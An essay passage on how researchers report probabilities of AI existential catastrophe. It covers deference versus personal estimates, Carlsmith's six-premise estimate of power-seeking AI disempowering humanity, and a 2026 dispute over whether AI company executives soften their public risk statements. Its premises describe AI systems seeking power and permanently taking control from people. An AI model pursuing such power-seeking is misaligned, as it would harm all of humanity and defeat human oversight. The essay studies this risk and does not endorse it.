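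If a researcher reports 15% without explaining that she adjusted it from 50% to account for disagreement, it looks like an independent judgement, and readers may count the disagreement twice. A colleague whose own estimate is 5% would move only to 10% if he averaged it with her 15%, but to 27.5% if he averaged it with her 50%. However, a member of the public who simply adopts her figure is better off with 15%, because 50% would leave him far more worried than she is.

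A researcher can therefore be honest or misleading whether she reports her personal estimate or one adjusted for disagreement. The norms of assertion mostly govern what she must say about the estimate she reports. Which one she should report depends on what her listeners will do with it.

### From the seminar to the legislature

The economist Scott Sumner defends his own theories but would enact the consensus policy if he were dictator. He compares himself to a worker ant nudging his profession towards the truth. In the passage Lewis quotes, Sumner accepts that this arrangement implies "two levels of belief about what is true". His view looks right to him from inside his own mind, but when he imagines looking from 20,000 miles out in space, he sees no objective reason to favour it over that of Paul Krugman, another economist.

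Sumner need not hold the odd belief that his own policy and the consensus policy are both best. In Barnett's terms, the view from inside his mind is an inclination, while the view from space determines what he should believe. He can therefore argue sincerely for his own policy while acting on the consensus.

Barnett gives a medical example of the same arrangement. Forty-five of fifty doctors think drug X works better than drug Y, and Holly is one of the five who prefer Y. When these doctors have disagreed before, the majority has been right nine times out of ten. Holly should give her patients X. But she may spend her research time on Y, because somebody should test it and she will probably do better work on the drug she finds more promising.

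Speaking in public is harder to classify than prescribing a drug, since a speaker both argues and influences what other people do. Barnett imagines a policy expert named Gavin who thinks a policy would do good, though most experts think it would do harm and have usually been right when they disagreed with him. Gavin should veto the policy if he is the governor, but if he sits on a committee of experts assessing it, he should argue for it, because the others can then find the flaw in his reasoning or discover that he was right.

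A researcher who testifies about AI risk before a legislature lacks Gavin's power as governor, but she also lacks his committee. Barnett's advice to speak up depends on the other committee members being good at judging the arguments directly. Most legislators can't tell whether an argument about training methods contains a mistake. They are more likely to judge the witness, so a confident, distinguished witness with a mistaken argument may persuade them more easily than she would her colleagues.

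Goldberg's account also implies that a researcher should be more careful when speaking to legislators than at a seminar. The less a speaker and her audience know about each other's purposes and assumptions, the higher the standard her assertions have to meet, because she can't tell how they will use the information. When they share very little, he thinks she should assert only what she knows. Legislators may not know that researchers sometimes defend positions they doubt, and may be about to vote. Fleisher thinks people who give advice on public policy should be guided by their beliefs and credences, not by endorsement.

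The conventions of a research seminar therefore don't carry over, but that doesn't mean she should give the legislature only the 15% figure. Legislators often hear several experts, and their staff may compare the figures. *Six Roles for Inclination* describes a patient who plans to give two doctors' opinions equal weight. If the second doctor already knows the first one's diagnosis, the paper recommends that the second report her inclination, so that the first diagnosis isn't counted twice. Witnesses who have read one another's estimates are in the second doctor's position. But a legislator who plans to act on one witness's advice, like the minister with one adviser, needs that witness's considered belief.

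A witness can't always tell which kind of listener she has, but she usually has time for more than one sentence. The knowledge norm gives her practical guidance here, though it seemed impossibly strict for statements about AI risk. It rules out "the risk is 50%", "the risk is 15%" and a sceptic's "the risk is 0.1%". It allows her to testify that her own analysis gives 50%, that many well-informed colleagues give much lower figures, and that she would plan for 15%, because she knows all three. If a legislator then asks what the risk really is, she should say that nobody knows.

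## Joseph Carlsmith's 5% and Jacob Coxon's resignation: the charge that public estimates are lowered

When a witness tells a legislator that the risk is 15%, the legislator can't tell from the number whether the witness adjusted her estimate because of her colleagues' opinions or lowered it to sound reasonable. In 2021 a critic said that effective altruists understated the risk in public, and in September 2026 a former employee said much the same about AI company executives.

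### The six premises behind Carlsmith's 5%

The first dispute began with a draft report that Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then working for Open Philanthropy, released in April 2021. He estimated the chance that power-seeking AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. The systems he considered would outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or hacking. They would also make and carry out plans, and understand how gaining power over people could help those plans succeed.

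Carlsmith split the catastrophe into six premises and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true.

| Premise | Probability, given the earlier ones | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
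| Some deployed systems seek power and do enormous damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Each probability assumes that the premises above it are true, so multiplying all six gives the chance that every premise is true. None of the six looks extreme, but modest changes to a couple of them change the result a lot. If both of the 40% entries were 60%, the product would be 11.6%. Carlsmith said he held the numbers "very lightly" and gave a range of 0.1% to 40% in a footnote.

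The product also leaves out catastrophes that could happen even if one of the premises is false. Carlsmith mentioned that someone might deploy a dangerous system by accident, or build one out of scientific curiosity when there was no strong incentive to. He didn't think such cases made up more than about half of the risk. If they made up half, the total would be about 10%.

### Bensinger's complaint

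Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers expect superhuman AI to be disastrous, thought 5% was far too low. He suspected a "multiple-stage fallacy", in which someone splits an event into many steps, gives each a moderate probability, and ends up with an overall probability much lower than the evidence supports. Another commenter replied that good forecasters often break questions into steps because people tend to overestimate the chance of dramatic events. But the longest chain that commenter remembered using had four steps.

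Bensinger's more basic reason for commenting was that he thought effective altruists had "a track record of low-balling probabilities of AI risk" in public. One of his two examples was from 2016, when Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at "at least 10% with moderate robustness, and at least 1% with high robustness". Transformative AI means AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, so this was a forecast of when such AI would arrive and didn't directly estimate the danger. Bensinger could see why someone would publish only a lower bound, which is easier to defend and may be enough to justify the action they want. But readers don't learn the actual estimate, and they remember the lowest number.

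His other example was 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation. In 2017 it put the risk of a "severe, even existential catastrophe" from AI within 100 years at between 1% and 10%. Bensinger had written the same year, relying on private correspondence, that at least 80% of the safety researchers at five leading organisations would put the risk of an *existential* catastrophe from unsolved technical problems above 10%. If he was right, 80,000 Hours had treated most specialists' estimates as too high to be credible, without telling its readers. Its range also covered a wider set of disasters than the one the specialists were worried about.

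Much depends on whether Bensinger was right about the specialists. One commenter offered to bet that his claim was false in 2021, and doubted that it had been true in 2017. Carlsmith said it conflicted with what he had heard from researchers outside MIRI. A later commenter estimated that safety researchers put the risk at about 30%, somewhat lower than Bensinger had expected, while Carlsmith, Karnofsky and 80,000 Hours all put it at about 3%. This commenter thought the low estimates were biased downwards, because a low number protects the credibility of a well-known person or organisation, and the high ones upwards, because people who choose to work on AI safety are unusually worried to begin with.

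Bensinger said it was much harder to judge whether Carlsmith was an example of the trend than whether the trend existed. He compared the trend to experts playing down their worries early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when each decision to sound calm might have seemed sensible but the public ended up with a distorted picture.

His examples show a habit of publishing cautious lower bounds and low ranges, but not that anyone believed a higher number. 80,000 Hours could have reached its range by deferring to machine learning researchers, whose median answer in a 2017 survey was 5%. In that case, its fault was not saying that it had sided with one group of experts against another, which was part of Bensinger's complaint.

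### Carlsmith's reply and his later figure

Carlsmith agreed that social pressure could lead people to give low numbers, and that a cautious person should pay attention to the higher estimates. But he wanted to keep what to prepare for separate from what is likely. He warned against choosing low numbers to avoid looking alarmist, and against choosing high numbers "for the sake of erring on the side of caution". He had tried to do neither, though he admitted that biases in both directions are hard to eliminate.

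He also explained why he hadn't adopted the safety researchers' view. He had consulted specialists, but he didn't think they deserved the deference that people give the UN's panel of climate scientists, partly because of who chooses to join the field. Another commenter noted that even the direction in which to correct for this self-selection is uncertain. If everyone's estimate contains random error, people who overestimate the risk will be more likely to join the field, and one should discount their estimates, but if estimates differ for some other reason, such as a better way of thinking about the problem, the discount could be a mistake.

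Carlsmith called his probabilities best guesses, and in this exchange he didn't say whether they allowed for disagreement. Bensinger had referred to their "all-things-considered probabilities", but he was using the phrase loosely. Carlsmith got the 5% by multiplying his own probabilities for six claims, so it was probably close to an independent impression, though other people's estimates may have affected those probabilities. Like Robins, he could also have had a total in mind before he chose the six probabilities, and the multiplication would look the same.

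In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. This isn't evidence that he believed more than 5% when he published the original figure, though Bensinger might take it as a sign that 5% had been too low all along. Carlsmith didn't classify the new estimate either, and he gave another lower bound, so readers couldn't tell whether he now thought 11% or 40%.

Carlsmith's estimate was lower than the safety researchers' because he disagreed with them and thought he had good reasons not to defer. Deferring to them would have raised his estimate. A critic can say that his reasons were wrong, but that is different from saying that he softened his estimate.

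### What Coxon said about executives

Jacob Coxon accused people of hiding what they believed. Coxon, 27, had worked for three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic on pretraining, the first and largest stage in training a language model. On 8 September 2026 he announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), a story from the Associated Press, quotes him as saying the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". More than 100 million people saw his posts within days.

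In the third post of his thread, Coxon accused executives of softening what they say in public. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), an article on a pseudonymous blog, quotes him as saying that they "couch their phrasing" when they talk to journalists, so as to seem sensible, and that they "express fear privately". Those words don't appear in the Associated Press story, in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) or in *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), an interview with Coxon for Axios, though all three quote other parts of the thread. The exact wording is therefore less certain than the rest of what he wrote, and it would be unwise to rely heavily on a single verb.

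Coxon didn't name an executive or report anybody's private probability, and he was vague about his own. The News International's *AI staff are 'genuinely frightened,' ex-Anthropic researcher says* (2026) reports that he told the BBC that failing to slow AI development soon carried "a strong chance" of ending humanity in the near term.

### What his colleagues confirmed

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied the next day that Coxon was correct: "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the probability above 10% within the next decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best. But he also said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*).

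Nolan compares Hubinger's figure with a 2022 survey in which the typical machine learning researcher gave a 10% chance of extinction or something similarly bad from losing control of AI. But the survey question had no ten-year limit and covered more than extinction, so Hubinger's estimate is considerably more alarming.

Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause extinction, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, reports that Joe Benton, an Anthropic safety researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for "extreme caution". According to paddo, two members of OpenAI's safety staff also said the companies should slow down.

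These replies are good evidence that people inside the companies are frightened, but much weaker evidence that executives tell the press something else. Hubinger and Marks described what people believe, and neither is quoted as saying that anyone conceals it. Benton's "broadly accurate" might cover the accusation about executives, or equally everything except that accusation.

Coxon himself told Mills that serious leaders in the industry were "on record" as expecting the potential for human extinction. Co-founders of Anthropic had also signed the July statement in which AI company employees asked the US government to help slow development. So the executives' fear was already public, and they could only have been hiding how strong it was.

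According to paddo, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz called the episode a "preference cascade", in which people who have kept an opinion to themselves start to state it when they see others doing so. The term therefore implies that AI staff had been softening what they said. In an information cascade like Carol's, by contrast, everyone sincerely believes what they say. Lichtenberg suggests an information cascade as one explanation for the public's reaction, and points out that true and false warnings can spread this way equally well. The size of Coxon's audience is therefore not evidence of whether he was right.

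### Amodei's partial agreement

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told CNN on 13 September that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him", according to paddo. They agreed more about the danger than about the remedy. Coxon had written that the solution might require a temporary ban on improving AI's capabilities. Amodei had said in an essay published the day before he spoke to CNN that pacing AI development "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026) quotes his argument that an extra year or two for alignment work could "greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong". He didn't say how large the risk was or how much the extra time would reduce it.

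Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone, describes Anderson Cooper's interview with Amodei in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (posted as So8res, 2026). Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. According to Soares, Amodei changed the subject to whether Coxon had mainly been criticising Anthropic, and his closest answer was that the "chance that things go wrong" was "not all that high".

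Soares considers this evasive, since leaders of AI companies regularly acknowledge a sizable chance of destroying humanity. He may be right that Amodei avoided the question. But the words don't prove that Amodei changed his estimate for television, because someone who puts the risk at 15% could truthfully call it "sizable" in one conversation and "not all that high" in another. A 15% risk would be high for a plane crash but low compared with the estimates of Soares and his colleagues.

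Amodei had also said "For too long the industry lied" about AI risks, according to the headline of CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, published on 13 September. Coming from the head of an AI company, the statement supports the general suspicion that companies have played down the danger, but it doesn't identify an executive who believed one probability and gave another.

A month earlier, some people had wanted Anthropic to run "a glitzy marketing campaign with a positive spin", according to a passage by Amodei that Willison (2026) reproduced on 16 August. Amodei said that such a campaign wouldn't win back trust, and denied that warnings from AI leaders were the main reason the public distrusts AI. The passage shows that he was under pressure to soften his message and that he rejected one form of that pressure in public.

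### Doubts about Coxon

Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months by his own account, or six weeks according to some critics. He worked on making models more capable, not on alignment. He may not have had many private conversations with Anthropic's executives in that time, although he had previously worked at OpenAI for much longer.

Some people suspected a publicity campaign. The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive quoting Coxon 18 minutes before his thread appeared, and three accounts that post about AI policy shared the thread within 15 minutes. paddo thinks this was an ordinary press embargo. Later in September the publication Pirate Wires claimed, citing unnamed sources, that a public relations firm had been booking his interviews, although he had said he wasn't working with any third party. SmokingJoe (2026) reposted the claim on the forum Free Republic in *Former Anthropic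 researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar*. If the claim is true, Coxon misled people about who was helping him, which is a reason to want confirmation of anything that only he reports, including what executives say in private.

The Associated Press story also mentions an old suspicion among sceptics that AI companies warn of extinction to make their products seem all-powerful. Coxon told Mills that he had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation, because he left two months before any of his shares would have vested. He still owned shares in OpenAI. The sceptics' theory is hard to reconcile with Coxon's accusation. If talk of extinction sells AI, executives should be exaggerating their fear in the press, but he said they were understating it. The same executive could, however, exaggerate to some audiences and understate to others.

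None of these doubts affects Hubinger's estimate, which he gave under his own name while Anthropic was still employing him.

### Christiano's estimate

Two months later Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and its safety committee, told the Dwarkesh Podcast that an AI takeover within the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that Christiano was speaking as a private citizen, not for the board.

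The headline's "about 10%" is more precise than what Christiano said. A number closer to 10% than to 1% could be as low as about 5.5% if one counts percentage points, or about 3.2% if one counts ratios, which is how people usually compare small risks. He did add that the risk would be "significantly more than" 10% if developers raced ahead without precautions.

Even the lower readings are alarming for a single year. Hubinger's figure, if it is exactly 10% and the risk is spread evenly, comes to about 1% a year. The two men were estimating different things, since an AI takeover needn't kill everyone, and Hubinger may expect most of the danger in particular years. But a listener who heard "10%" from both would miss that their time limits differ, which matters as much as the number.

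Christiano didn't say whether he had adjusted his estimate for other people's views. He supported it with evidence, including hundreds of mathematical results that AI systems had produced in about a month. He also admitted that few people shared his view that companies should stop improving their training algorithms for now. This suggests that the estimate was his independent impression. It may also be his all-things-considered credence, if he thinks he has better evidence than the people who disagree.

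### The case for moderation

Humility is one good reason some people have for stating a lower number, or none. *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that beyond about five years accuracy is "so hard to estimate that it renders the forecast almost useless" for policy. It adds that experts consistently overestimate the risks that come from their own field. Somebody who accepts both claims should distrust a specialist's 40%, including her own if she is one. That justifies changing her estimate or giving a wide range, as Carlsmith did, but it doesn't justify believing 40% and saying 10%. Bensinger made a similar point about 80,000 Hours when he wrote that "Uncertainty isn't an argument for optimism".

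Another reason is to avoid a false alarm. Forlini (2026), who reports on AI for Fortune, complained that Coxon's post was one more warning that left the public "unsettled, anxious, and unsure what to do next". Carlsmith also remarked on the danger of high numbers. People who exaggerate a risk can cause panic or bad laws, and are less likely to be believed next time. But understating a risk can do similar harm, so this consideration favours accuracy more than low numbers. Forlini's complaint is about the lack of advice, which Coxon could have added without changing his estimate.

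The third reason is that officials may stop listening to someone who sounds extreme. People often attribute this reasoning to others but seldom give it as their own, perhaps because an official who read it would stop trusting them. Bensinger gave the fairest statement of something like it while criticising it, writing that a lower bound can be "sufficient for the set of actions we're currently trying to justify". An adviser who puts the risk at 50% might reason that 10% is enough to justify testing AI systems before release, and that a minister who hears 50% will turn to another adviser.

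This could work for a while. But a minister choosing between testing AI systems and halting their development needs to know whether the risk is nearer 10% or 50%, and the adviser has taken that choice away from him. The adviser could get most of the benefit honestly by saying "at least 10%, and I think it's higher", or by explaining the case for testing without giving a number.

The prediction that officials would stop listening also looked doubtful by 2026. Within about two days of Coxon's posts and Hubinger's reply, Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders was preparing a bill to pause AI development. Lichtenberg thinks the timing helped, because voters had already turned against data centres that spring. In 2016 or 2021, a writer may well have been right to expect ridicule for saying 30%.

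### Telling deference from softening

The first check is whether a speaker gives the same number in private. A researcher who has deferred to her colleagues believes the adjusted figure, so she should give it to a close friend and use it for her own decisions. If she tells the friend 40% and a reporter 10%, she should have explained to one of them that the two numbers are answers to different questions.

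There is no sign that Carlsmith had a higher private estimate. The private correspondence that Bensinger mentioned was about other researchers. Coxon's claim about the executives would be the right kind of evidence if he had reported any probabilities, but he reported fear. Someone facing an operation with a 10% chance of death would be frightened, but could still discuss the odds calmly in public. An executive could likewise tell a reporter "10%" and then admit to a colleague that he is terrified without contradicting himself.

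It also helps to know whether the speaker discloses the adjustment. Other people can check a claim like "I get 40%, but I've moved halfway towards my colleagues' 10%" by asking who the colleagues are and what they think. Carlsmith did well to publish all six probabilities and his range, though he left it unclear whether other people's views had influenced them. 80,000 Hours did badly if Bensinger's account is right. Amodei's "not all that high" contains no number to adjust. Disclosure doesn't prove sincerity, because someone who is softening her estimate can invent colleagues' opinions as an excuse. But the excuse commits her to a starting point and a method, which she will have to follow even when she dislikes the result.

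A harder question is whether the speaker would adjust upwards as readily as downwards. Carlsmith's record is mixed. He declined to move up towards safety researchers because they are a self-selected group, and readers can't tell whether he would have been as strict with a self-selected group of optimists. A year later he did raise his estimate, which someone determined to sound moderate would probably not have announced. An executive who says his number is low out of respect for other experts should raise it when his own head of alignment science says more than 10% within a decade, unless he had already allowed for that view. No executive in this dispute published figures from before and after Hubinger's reply, so nobody can check whether any of them adjusted.

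Finally, the number might change with the audience. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) quotes Geoffrey Hinton as saying that 10% within 20 years would be a reasonable number if he were advising governments, alongside his remark that he actually thinks the risk is above 50%. An honest speaker may give different numbers, though it looks bad, because a fellow researcher and a minister with one adviser need different ones. She has to tell each of them whether the number is her personal estimate or one adjusted for disagreement, and neither number should depend on what the audience would like to hear.

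Carlsmith seems to have given everyone the same figure, and Christiano's statements to different audiences are also consistent. A week before the podcast, he told a lecture audience in Toronto that an AI takeover was a high risk within three years. At 10% a year, the risk over three years would be about 27%, which most people would call high. Like Marks, he was careful to say that he was speaking for himself, so his estimate is not evidence of what the OpenAI Foundation's board believes or would say.

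Nolan points out that Anthropic and OpenAI must both describe their risks to investors before selling shares to the public. These disclosures could provide a good test of whether executives soften their public estimates, because a company has strong legal reasons not to understate a danger in them. If a company plainly warned investors about extinction while its chief executive told television viewers not to worry, that would be evidence of softening. The evidence would be imperfect, since lawyers like to list every conceivable risk and rarely attach probabilities.

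By these tests, Carlsmith disagreed openly with people who were more worried than he was, so the charge of softening his estimate doesn't apply to him. The charge against the executives is unproven. Deference could explain why an executive sounds calmer in public than in private, but none of those quoted in this dispute offered that explanation, and Coxon clearly thought the executives were protecting their image. Settling the matter would require knowing their private probabilities. An anonymous survey asking senior staff the same question that reporters ask them would be a cheap way to start.

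### How a sincere estimate can inherit other people's softening

A researcher can pass all of these tests and still publish a number that is too low. Suppose her own reasoning leads to 40% and her colleagues say 10% in public, but they really believe 20%. If she gives their view half the weight, she arrives at 25%. Had they been candid, she would have arrived at 30%. She will tell her friends 25%, explain how she got there and defend it to any audience, and she will be sincere throughout. In general, if her colleagues understate their beliefs by *s* and she gives them a weight of 1 − *w*, her estimate falls by

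$$(1-w)\,s$$

With log-odds pooling, her colleagues' softening would lower her estimate from 29% to about 21%.

The effect builds up when people speak in turn. Suppose everyone in a field would reach 30% by their own reasoning. Each person forms a belief by averaging that 30% with the mean of the figures already published, then reports two thirds of that belief to sound sensible. The first speaker has nobody to defer to, so she believes 30% and says 20%. The second believes 25% and says 16.7%. The third believes about 24% and says 16%. Eventually the published figures settle at 15% and people's beliefs at 22.5%, even though everyone's own reasoning still leads to 30%.

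Half of the missing 15 percentage points comes from each speaker's own softening, and the other half comes from other people's softening, which the speaker has absorbed without knowing it. If everyone in the field became completely honest tomorrow, they would start by saying 22.5% and would get back to 30% only as the new figures gradually outweighed the old ones.

This problem is separate from double counting, and publishing the calculation doesn't fix it. A researcher who names her colleagues and states how much weight she gave them has described her method correctly, but she used wrong figures. People who overstate the risk to get attention also raise the sincere estimates of anyone who defers to them.

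If she suspects that her colleagues soften their estimates by half, she could double their 10% before averaging it with her own 40%. But if they meant 10%, she will get 30% instead of 25%, because she replaced their judgement with her suspicion. It would be better to ask them privately or use anonymous surveys. She can also rely more on their arguments, which she can assess whatever number they give.

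She should also revise her estimate when other people become more candid. Suppose she put the risk at 5% partly because people at AI companies sounded calm in the press, and she now concludes from Hubinger's reply that they were more worried than they sounded. She should raise her estimate, even though she has learned nothing new about AI.
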